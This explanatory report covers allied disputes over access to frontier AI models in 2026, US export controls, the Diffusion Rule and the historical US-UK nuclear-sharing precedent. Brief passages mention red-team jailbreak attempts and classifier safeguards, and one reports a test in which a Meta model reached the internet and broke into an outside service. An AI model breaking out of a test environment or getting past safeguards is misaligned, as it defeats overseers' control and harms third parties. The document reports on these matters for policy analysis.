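# Allied disputes over sharing frontier AI capabilities and safety research

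## What allies share about AI, and who can withhold it

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude AI models, to block all foreign nationals from using two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States, with no exception for citizens of allied countries or Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could be sure of complying only by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans.

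Fable and Mythos are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build most frontier models. Other governments want to test these models before public release, use them to defend their networks, and hear quickly when one has caused harm. States with a US defence treaty or intelligence pact, along with the rest of the G7 and the European Union, generally expect better treatment than other governments do, but few have any legal means of insisting on it.

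### What there is to share

The most sensitive item is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model on their own computers without the developer, remove its safeguards with some further training, and pass copies on. An ally with the weights of Fable 5 could have kept using it on 13 June. Developers guard their weights because they cannot recall copies.

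Secrecy, though, tends to delay access to these capabilities by months rather than prevent it permanently. Some developers, including the leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, found that two of these open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

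Most users, including governments, can only use a model over the internet. They send requests to the developer's computers, which run the model and return answers. The developer can cut off access at any moment, as the June order showed. The model's skill can leak through distillation, in which someone sends it a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Users also reveal information to the developer. An allied ministry that asks Claude to check its code is showing that code to Anthropic, an American company, which keeps all traffic on its strongest models for thirty days, with exemptions for some organisations, so that it can investigate misuse.

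### Mythos, Fable and Project Glasswing

Access with relaxed safeguards is riskier to share. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two models in the June order, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor requests to it, and when they detect one that concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or that looks like distillation, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said at the launch on 9 June that this happened in fewer than five per cent of sessions. Mythos has some of those blocks lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to approved users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the latest versions in November, and they keep this arrangement.

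The blocks matter because a model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders, who write patches, and attackers, who write exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw to get in. Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking tool, and it attributed the skill to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing* reported. Any developer whose models get good enough at programming should therefore expect the same. Flaws also remain dangerous after they are published, because some users have not yet installed the fix. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public.

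Anthropic responded by giving defenders access first. Through Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April 2026, it gave chosen organisations Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All the launch partners are American. More than forty other organisations also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

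*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first progress report on the project, states that about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic also ran the model over more than a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. These are the company's own figures, but outside security firms did most of the checking on a sample of 1,752. About 91 per cent of the sample were real flaws, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated, so the true number of serious flaws is well below 6,202.

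Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Of 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, 75 had patches by then, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A list of those would be very valuable to an intelligence service, and an ally whose hospitals run the affected software has an interest in knowing what is on it.

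On 2 June, ten days before the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic had worked on the expansion for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Access has since widened a good deal. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October, even an individual researcher with a passport and a phone camera can apply for the lowest of three tiers, which covers defensive work. The middle tier is for organisations, including government teams, that test systems by carrying out authorised attacks on them. The top tier is for tests on systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks, and Anthropic reviews every application to it together with the US government. Most infrastructure operators will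 not need the top tier, but a European grid company that does is in effect applying to the US government as well.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert cannot ask the model for an exploit. By the same reasoning, a government or company could help protect an ally at less risk by sharing the model's findings and fixes instead of access to the model, although the ally would then learn only about the problems the model's owner had chosen to look for.

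### Tests, findings and warnings

Early test access lets a government body examine a model before release. In Britain, that body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. It has over a hundred technical staff. Its own website lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the government's page on it lists it under the Cabinet Office. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

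Testers try to find out how much a model would add to what a malicious person could do anyway. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, also planned to test models as agents, which pursue long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. Sometimes developers give testers more access than any customer gets. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary work of this kind that Anthropic and OpenAI did with both institutes in 2025.

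A tester who finds a weakness early gives the developer time to fix it, but the tester then knows about the weakness too. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past nearly all of a model's safeguards, and they found none in more than a thousand hours. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first session. Notes from that session would be about as sensitive as anything on this list except the model's weights, so any ranking of what allies share can only be rough.

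The software that runs tests is easier to share. AISI built a tool called Inspect and made it available to everyone in May 2024, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. Several institutes in other countries, including the United States, now use it, which gives the international network of such bodies a common tool. techUK (2024), a British trade association, says AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, since a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to pass. Some tests also draw on knowledge about weapons that a state would never publish. This was part of the original case for a public institute. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued that only governments can run tests bearing on national security, because the tests need very sensitive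 knowledge.

Some chemistry tests are public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers one called DualChem, which Scale AI produced with the American institute, CAISI (FedScoop spells it with an extra S).

Allies can use the results of AI safety tests to prepare for threats, but criminals could use them to learn which model helps most with a given crime. AISI counts sharing its findings with allies among its tasks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI, its American counterpart, had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House. Allies now receive CAISI's findings only if someone in Washington decides to send them.

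Incident reports are the least technical item. They describe something that has already gone wrong, so the recipient can check its own systems for the same problem. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes a case from 2026 in which a mistaken setting during a security firm's test let a Meta model reach the internet and break into an outside service. Companies mostly fear that a leaked report would embarrass them, though a detailed one can also show others how to repeat the incident. The reports lose value by the day, so a late one can be nearly as bad as none.

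### Who can withhold

AI companies are the first to decide who gets access to their models, and they set the terms by contract. As early as 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, holding back the full version for fear of disinformation. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticises the way each company sets its own access tiers, with no common criteria that outsiders can see and no clear way for those excluded to appeal.

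Governments mostly cannot overrule a company's refusal. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it depends on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. In July 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that legislation might eventually come, and that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave AISI their recent main models before release.

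The European Union relies on legal powers instead. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on the makers of general-purpose models, can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate models under Article 92, with outside experts if needed. Yet RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. AISI is not a regulator, which probably helps explain why it gained access first.

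The US government has the most power to withhold AI from allies because the companies are subject to its law. Its formal tool is export control, a legal limit on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign people. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main system. Usually a company checks whether its product is on a list and, if so, applies for a licence. But BIS can also write privately to a single company to say that a particular item now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and the letter to Anthropic was one. The US government doesn't have to consult allies before sending such a letter or tell them afterwards.

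Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is known as a deemed export. For example, a California company that shows controlled source code to a French engineer in its office is treated as having exported the code to France. According to BIS's guidance, *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to naturalised US citizens or US permanent residents.

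Whether using a model online counts as an export is unsettled. Weights are probably technology in the legal sense, so giving them to a foreigner would be a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay published after the June order, argues that use is different because a user sees an answer and never the weights or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

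The government would most likely reply that a user who asks a model enough questions can copy much of what it can do, a process called distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also, with effort, turn a finished program back into something like its source code, yet the rules exclude finished programs from the definition of a deemed export. The parallel is fair, but it would be awkward for Anthropic to press, since the company has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories distil its models. For an ally, the doctrine may matter less than the timing, because a company that gets such a letter obeys at once and the legal argument comes later.

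Export controls aimed at rivals can also restrict allies. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule meant to stop customers in restricted countries from renting remote access abroad to advanced chips they cannot buy. It requires licences for the chips in data centres that do significant computing for Chinese companies, among others. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also adds licence requirements for five more countries, on the ground that chips might be diverted through them. One of the five is Thailand, a US treaty ally.

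Washington can also ask companies to withhold models from allies. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and 17 days passed before access returned. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had already set up a "voluntary" process for the US government to see the most capable models before anyone else, with a classified threshold for which models qualify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials had finished the testing framework in August but had still not released it in September. Allies that have not seen the framework cannot easily object to it.

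Allies can also withhold information by classifying it. techUK noted that AISI publishes only selected results and holds back those that touch on national security. Intelligence partners also usually follow the rule that whoever receives a secret may not pass it on without the consent of the state it came from. Britain could therefore learn of a danger from American sources and be unable to warn France without American consent.

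Three security bodies make many of these choices. The US National Security Agency breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's most sensitive networks, so when it learns of a new security flaw, it can either have the flaw repaired or keep it secret and use it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises the country on defending its computers, but it is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which faces the same choice. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates cyber policy across American agencies whose interests in a given secret may differ.

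## Nuclear secrets and safety devices shared with allies after 1943

The disputes over AI are too recent for anyone to know how they will turn out. The only comparable case with a known outcome is the quarrel between the United States and Britain over atomic secrets, which ran from the early 1940s to 1958. Historians have since read official papers from both sides.

### From pooling to a ban

Britain was the first to resist cooperation. In 1941 its scientists had a detailed plan for a uranium bomb and believed they were ahead. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that the British showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned against letting even a trusted neighbour build the plant, because he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". Within a year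 the American programme had far outgrown the British one, which could not find the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans saw little reason to share.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the secret *Quebec Agreement* in August 1943, pooling the two countries' scientists and resources. Each side promised not to use the bomb against a third country, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent. Its terms on sharing information were narrower than the British later remembered. Scientists working on the same problem could exchange everything, but exchanges about large plants needed a special arrangement each time. Churchill also left any post-war commercial benefits to Roosevelt's judgement.

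Neither leader told their legislature. In September 1944 they signed a second secret paper promising full collaboration after the war, and Roosevelt died the following April without telling anyone in his government about it. His successor, Harry Truman, signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada in November 1945. When Britain then asked for help with plutonium reactors, Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science. American officials also disliked the idea of putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's special assistant for atomic energy.

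Congress wrote the refusal into law in August 1946 with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. His original bill allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, while Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and British authorities soon arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project in Montreal. Brown shows the effect in the heading of the bill's Section 10, which changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

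The final text forbade exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category called restricted data, which covered making weapons, producing their explosive material and using that material for power. A court could impose death or life imprisonment for sharing such data only if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended the sentence. An official who passed data on simply to help Britain risked up to twenty years in prison. Histories often say, wrongly, that the Act threatened death for sharing such data with an ally.

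Section 8 of the Act allowed a treaty approved by the Senate, or an international agreement that Congress approved later, to override the ban. The Quebec Agreement had neither form of approval. Churchill told the House of Commons in 1954 that it had been too secret to put before Parliament, so the question of ratifying it never arose in either country, according to Hansard (1954), the official record of debates.

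Senator McMahon seems not to have known about the Quebec Agreement when he sponsored the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Churchill showed it to him at the British Embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952. According to Churchill's account in Hansard, McMahon replied that there would have been no Act if the senators had seen the agreement. McMahon soon said publicly that nobody had told his committee about the wartime agreements. In his reply to Churchill, he probably overstated the difference the agreement would have made, because Truman's government was already refusing to share plant designs months before the Act passed. When the agreement came before Congress in 1947, people who saw the bomb as America's guarantee of security disliked Britain's right to consent to its use.

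*What's the Context?* (2022), by British government historians, adds that Washington did not think it was in its interest to help Britain, which, with its scientists returning from the American project, was the next country likely to be able to build a bomb.

### What the ban cost each side

The British went ahead alone when the country was close to bankrupt. A British Academy chronology records that in October 1946 the two main economic ministers argued against spending £30–40 million over five years on a uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, overruled them, insisting on a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". A small group of ministers approved the weapon the following January, without the economic ministers. The programme took roughly 11 per cent of the Ministry of Supply's budget from 1946 to 1952, according to the UK Defence Journal.

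Britain tested its bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952. Within a month the United States had tested a thermonuclear device, a far more powerful weapon, so Britain had caught up with a technology the Americans were already moving beyond. Leonard Owen, an engineer on the British programme, still thought the McMahon Act was one of the best things that could have happened, because it made the British work things out for themselves.

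Under an arrangement of July 1946, the United States and Britain split new uranium ore equally. By 1947 Britain was piling up ore it could not yet use while the American programme ran short. According to Arneson, the Americans therefore wanted to dispose of the British stockpile, limit how much Britain could store, and secure a good share of the Belgian Congo's production. Under a compromise reached in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore, Britain lost its right of consent over the bomb's use, and technical exchange resumed in nine agreed areas. Arneson conceded that in practice the Americans shared less than Britain would have liked.

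The ban also failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, which tested one in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, had given Soviet intelligence material from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, during the war. His confession in early 1950 counted against Britain in Washington and ended talks on closer cooperation. In 1951 Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British Embassy in Washington, defected to the Soviet Union. The Americans had good reason to suspect British security, but cutting Britain off did little about the damage already done.

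The United States had based bombers in Britain since 1948, but the British did not know the American plan for using them. Brown says this severely limited Britain's own defence planning.

### How sharing came back

Congress made a first narrow exception to the 1946 Act in *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed some restricted data to go to other countries under conditions that included a decision by the president. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, was ashamed of the Act and called it a terrible piece of legislation. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 loosened the rules further, but powerful members of Congress still resisted, and in 1956 their objections forced Eisenhower to withdraw an offer of submarine reactor technology.

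On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that they were behind. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower within a week to propose pooling their efforts, and by the end of the month they had agreed in principle. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test came on 8 November, after those talks but before the detailed negotiations. Sputnik therefore seems to have persuaded Eisenhower to cooperate, while the British bomb made it easier to convince Congress that the exchange would benefit both countries.

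The United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Congress had just amended the law to let weapon design information go to an ally, but only one that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons itself. This condition protected against spreading the bomb to new countries, but it also meant that the ally best able to manage alone got the most help. Britain's expensive independent programme had in effect regained it access to American cooperation.

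The U.S. Code, in *Policy of Commission*, still forbids exchanging restricted data with other nations except through the listed legal routes. Sharing with Britain remains an exception, and the two governments extended their agreement indefinitely in November 2024.

Restored access raised the problem of dependence. In 1949 Britain had refused an American offer of ready-made bombs in return for curbing its own programme, because it believed a first-class power should not depend on others for such a weapon. Since the 1960s, however, its submarines have carried American missiles with British warheads. Plesch (2008) argues in *Britain's WMD dependency* that Britain has no independence in buying its nuclear system and would have great difficulty using it without the United States, even in the short term. Defenders of the arrangement point to the money it saves.

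### Locks for weapons

The dispute over the McMahon Act was mostly about sharing knowledge of how to make a bomb. Knowledge of how to prevent accidental or unauthorized detonation has been handled differently.

The best-known device of this kind is the permissive action link, a lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. Early versions were little more than locks on the firing system. Later ones encrypt some of the information the weapon needs to fire, and anti-tamper systems can wreck the weapon if someone tries to bypass the lock.

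The United States first needed these locks because of its allies. By 1960 it had supplied nuclear warheads for aircraft and missiles operated by West German, Italian and Turkish forces, with a handful of American soldiers keeping custody. Members of Congress who toured the bases were alarmed, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The locks allowed the United States to provide weapons to its allies while still deciding whether they could be used.

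Britain had far better access to American technology but was slower to adopt code locks for its own weapons. Until 1998, the Royal Air Force kept a bomb that technicians armed using a cylindrical key, similar to a bicycle lock key. The Royal Navy had objected to code locks decades earlier because they implied its officers might disobey orders.

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt the idea. He explained the principle but gave no designs. France, an ally, received more help, but in secret. From the early 1970s, French weapon scientists explained their plans, and American officials indicated when they were on the wrong track. This helped France with both warhead design and safety while keeping to a narrow reading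 of the law.

Other countries got less help. In the 1990s the United States turned down Chinese requests for help with warhead locks, partly for fear of revealing how its own warheads worked. After the attacks of September 2001 it spent almost $100 million on fences, detection equipment and training to help Pakistan guard its arsenal, but withheld the locks. Pakistani officers were also wary of American locks, which they feared might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons.

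In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia. He found that these decisions depended heavily on how complex the technology was. The idea of a code lock, or of a rule that two people must act together, can be explained in a speech. More complex devices require tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. By the 1990s engineers were building locks deep inside the warhead, so teaching someone to make one meant discussing the warhead too. Such transfers need trust between the scientists on each side, and American and Russian weapon laboratories had built some after the Cold War. Contacts with Chinese laboratories were newer and collapsed in the late 1990s amid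 accusations of spying.

There are only four cases, and all of them involve rivals or uneasy partners. Trust and technical difficulty are also hard to separate because the countries Washington trusted least made the most difficult requests. Still, Britain, a closer ally, fits the pattern too. Its scientists have met their American counterparts in joint working groups since the 1958 agreement, and in such meetings people can pass on what a document leaves out.

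Experts can also stay in contact when cooperation between their governments breaks down. The United States and China opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but official cooperation has since stopped. NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, still brought specialists from both countries to the centre in July 2026 (NTI, 2026).

### What carries over to AI

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example of the locks to AI. It suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, and that contact between experts now could make later cooperation possible. But technical help might also advance Chinese AI, so RAND considers risk management procedures and incident reporting safer to share. Sharing with an ally should be easier than sharing with China, but the ranking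 is still useful because it separates what a government can explain in a document from what would require giving access to the model.

Safety work is harder to separate from capabilities in AI than it was in nuclear weapons. A code lock does not make a warhead more powerful, but a developer can use a test of how well a model breaks into computers to decide which of its skills to improve. This overlap matters in judging whether withholding safety research leaves everyone at greater risk.

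The British experience is more relevant to how long promises last. Roosevelt's assurances to Britain were secret and personal, and they lapsed within months of his death. Sharing became dependable only after Congress changed the law. Allied access to American AI models now rests largely on company contracts and voluntary arrangements, which are public in outline but no harder to withdraw than Roosevelt's assurances were. An online model also resembles a weapon with an American lock, because an ally can use it only as long as the company, or the US government acting through the company, allows.

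Frontier AI differs greatly from atomic weapons, however. Atomic weapons were state secrets made in state laboratories, and the 1946 Act could work by keeping a limited number of people silent. Companies build frontier AI models with private money and many foreign employees, and sell access to millions of customers. Withholding a model from allies can interrupt a service that their hospitals and banks already use, and American customers may lose it too, as the order of June 2026 showed.

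Britain took almost six years to test its first bomb after its ministers decided to build one, while openly published AI models trail the best closed ones by only months. A ban on sharing would therefore delay allies much less today, though even a short delay can matter a great deal to an ally under attack. Britain also had uranium that the Americans wanted, and few allies today have anything comparable to bargain with. The clearest exception is the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

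## The 2025 US rule that ranked countries for AI chips and model weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the Diffusion Rule, ranked the world's countries by how freely their companies could buy advanced AI chips. It favoured eighteen partners, including the Netherlands. The bureau issued it in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, as an interim final rule, a type that takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. The Trump administration dropped it two days before the 15 May deadline for companies to comply. The rule remains a detailed public record of which allies Washington was prepared to trust with AI, and on what conditions.

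Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. BIS began requiring licences to export such chips to China in October 2022 and later added more countries. The Diffusion Rule extended the requirement to the whole world, with exceptions. It also covered chips made abroad, because BIS claims authority over foreign products that depend on certain American technology.

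### Three groups of countries

The rule treated Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, most strictly. BIS already refused most chip sales to them, and the rule did not change that.

The favoured partners were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy the best chips without a licence. They had to certify once that, without permission from BIS, they would not pass the chips on to companies from elsewhere or rent them to such companies for training the largest models.

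Every other country fell into a middle group, which faced a cap. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the favoured list. Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece, Czechia and the three Baltic states were among those left out, as were Switzerland, Israel and Singapore. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were not on it, so a defence treaty with the United States was not enough to qualify.

BIS favoured places that passed two tests. The government needed measures to stop advanced technology leaking to other countries, and the economy had to be one in which firms would use advanced AI to further security interests shared with the United States. BIS listed the places that passed but did not explain why any particular country failed. The second test probably helped Ireland, which is militarily neutral but hosts many American companies' data centres. It also resembles the "substantial progress" condition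 that Britain had to meet in 1958.

The list divided the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely. A German company could buy chips without a licence but needed BIS's approval to send them on to a Polish customer.

### What the cap came to in chips

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of trillions of calculations a chip does each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, does about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,840.

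Each middle-group country could receive chips totalling 790 million TPP under ordinary licences from 2025 to the end of 2027. An H100 is rated at 15,840 TPP, so the cap allowed roughly 50,000 of them for all of a country's companies, universities and ministries together. A country that bought newer chips would have got fewer, because they have higher ratings. BIS would normally approve applications up to the cap and would refuse any after that, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

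A government could get its country's cap raised to as much as double by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. Small orders required only notice to BIS, not a licence. The table converts each allowance into H100s.

| Route for a middle-group buyer | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
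| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National authorisation, per company per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National authorisation, per company per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

### Authorisations for companies

The national authorisation in the table allowed a single company to buy chips outside its country's cap. For example, a Polish data centre operator could apply to BIS for approval as a trusted buyer, and its chips would then not count against Poland's cap of 50,000. BIS set the company ceilings to allow clusters about twelve months, or one generation, behind those it expected the most advanced models to need.

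AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, sets out demanding conditions. The operator's government first had to reach an arrangement with Washington. The operator had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain networking equipment from Chinese companies. It also had to show that it could prove the chips were still in the country, for instance by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers. Twice a year it had to send BIS a list of its current customers, which would have included any allied government whose ministries rented computing from it.

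Companies based in the United States or one of the eighteen partners could apply for a universal authorisation, a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Holders could place no more than 25 per cent of their total AI computing power outside the United States and the eighteen partners, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

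An American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s would have had to keep the equivalent of 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, including up to 70,000 in Poland. One American company could have installed more chips in Poland than all Polish buyers together could import under ordinary licences. The chips would have been in Poland, but their owner would have answered to BIS. The requirement to keep half at home also limited how much American companies could build in favoured partner countries such as Britain and Japan.

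### The control on weights

The Diffusion Rule also introduced the first American export control on model weights. It covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10^26 calculations. BIS used training computation as a proxy for ability because models trained with more computation generally perform better. It judged that controlling models below the threshold would achieve nothing, because they were already on computers around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

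Training compute is only a rough measure of a model's capability, and the chip cap would not by itself have kept a country below the 10^26 threshold. Running at full speed, 50,000 H100s perform 10^26 calculations on 16-bit numbers in a little over three weeks. Real training runs are much slower, though, and a country would have had to put its whole three-year allowance into one project. BIS was also counting on the leading developers to move to clusters many times larger.

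The rule exempted open models, however much computing power was used to train them. BIS knew of none above the threshold at the time, and it considered the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also saw benefits for small companies, such as those building translation tools, and for researchers studying safety and defence against cyberattacks. It concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. Developers could also train an open model further, within limits, without making it subject to the control.

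The exemption also affected closed models. BIS would not require a licence for a closed model weaker than the strongest open one, since anyone wanting to misuse AI could download the open one instead. The licensing threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. The gap between open and closed models is now short, so the control would cover only a fairly narrow band of the newest closed models.

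The rule's treatment of a data centre in an allied country depended on where the owner was based. A British company could store the weights of a controlled American model in Britain without a licence if the building met American security standards. These included the controls required for FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and a yearly check by an assessor accredited by the US government. Server rooms could not have windows, and guards had to patrol at all hours unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response.

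A Polish company in Warsaw needed a licence to hold the model's weights, and BIS would normally refuse it. But an American or British company could hold the same weights in its own Warsaw data centre if it met the security standards, so Poland could have hosted the model without any Polish institution being able to keep a copy.

The control covered models that allies built themselves. If a French developer had trained a closed model above the threshold on chips that BIS controlled, American export law would have applied to the weights, even if no American had worked on the model. The developer could normally have sent them to a German company under the same exception as American weights, but would have needed Washington's permission to send them to a Polish company's own data centre.

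BIS placed no new restrictions on people abroad who used a model through an app or a connection to the developer's computers. It presented this as a way for the world to benefit from AI while the weights stayed secure. The June 2026 order to Anthropic went further by restricting such use.

### The objections and the American answer

On the day BIS announced the rule, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to its restrictions on some EU member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling it chips without limits was in America's interest. Poland, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, also protested being placed in the middle group.

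American companies also objected. Nvidia complained that the rule covered technology already in wide use and would weaken American companies without making the country safer. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries in the middle group, such as Poland and Switzerland, would come to doubt their supply of American chips and turn to China. Both companies stood to lose sales, but Smith's argument does not depend on that. A buyer planning a data centre needs to know that it can expand, and it could not know this when BIS had fixed the cap only up to 2027.

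BIS argued in the rule that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy restricted chips. It considered model weights even riskier because a thief could send them anywhere instantly. It added that some risk remained even with an approved buyer in an allied country that had a robust export control system.

This is a good argument for tracking sales everywhere, but a weaker one for treating Poland differently from Germany, because BIS gave no evidence that chips were leaking through Poland. A cap limits the damage where inspectors cannot check every buyer, but inspections would also limit it, and the rule already required them for companies that wanted large numbers of chips.

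### Withdrawal and the export programme

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined diplomatic relations. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, promised to share American AI with trusted foreign countries while keeping it from adversaries. The diplomatic reason was close to the allies' own complaint, though the administration had not objected to export controls themselves.

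The promised replacement did not come for eighteen months. Meanwhile, the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations but was not enforced, and companies were unsure which parts still applied, since some only codified earlier BIS guidance.

The administration turned first to promoting exports. President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October, his 90-day deadline. The program supports "full-stack" packages, which Steptoe describes as combining chips and servers with data systems, AI models, security software and cloud services. Groups of companies propose packages, and the department chooses which to back.

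Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) reported that chosen companies would get federal loans, government investment and faster licences, and that American diplomats would help with target countries such as Britain, which had just signed a technology pact with Washington. The actual call for proposals made weaker commitments. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a chosen package "may" receive government help with promotion, priority in licence reviews and referrals for federal financing.

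The call was open from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The Commerce Department described the intended customers as "trusted partners", a less specific term than the list of eighteen, from which a government could at least tell whether it was included. The department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), issued on 6 July, reported that officials had received 78 applications and would review each one.

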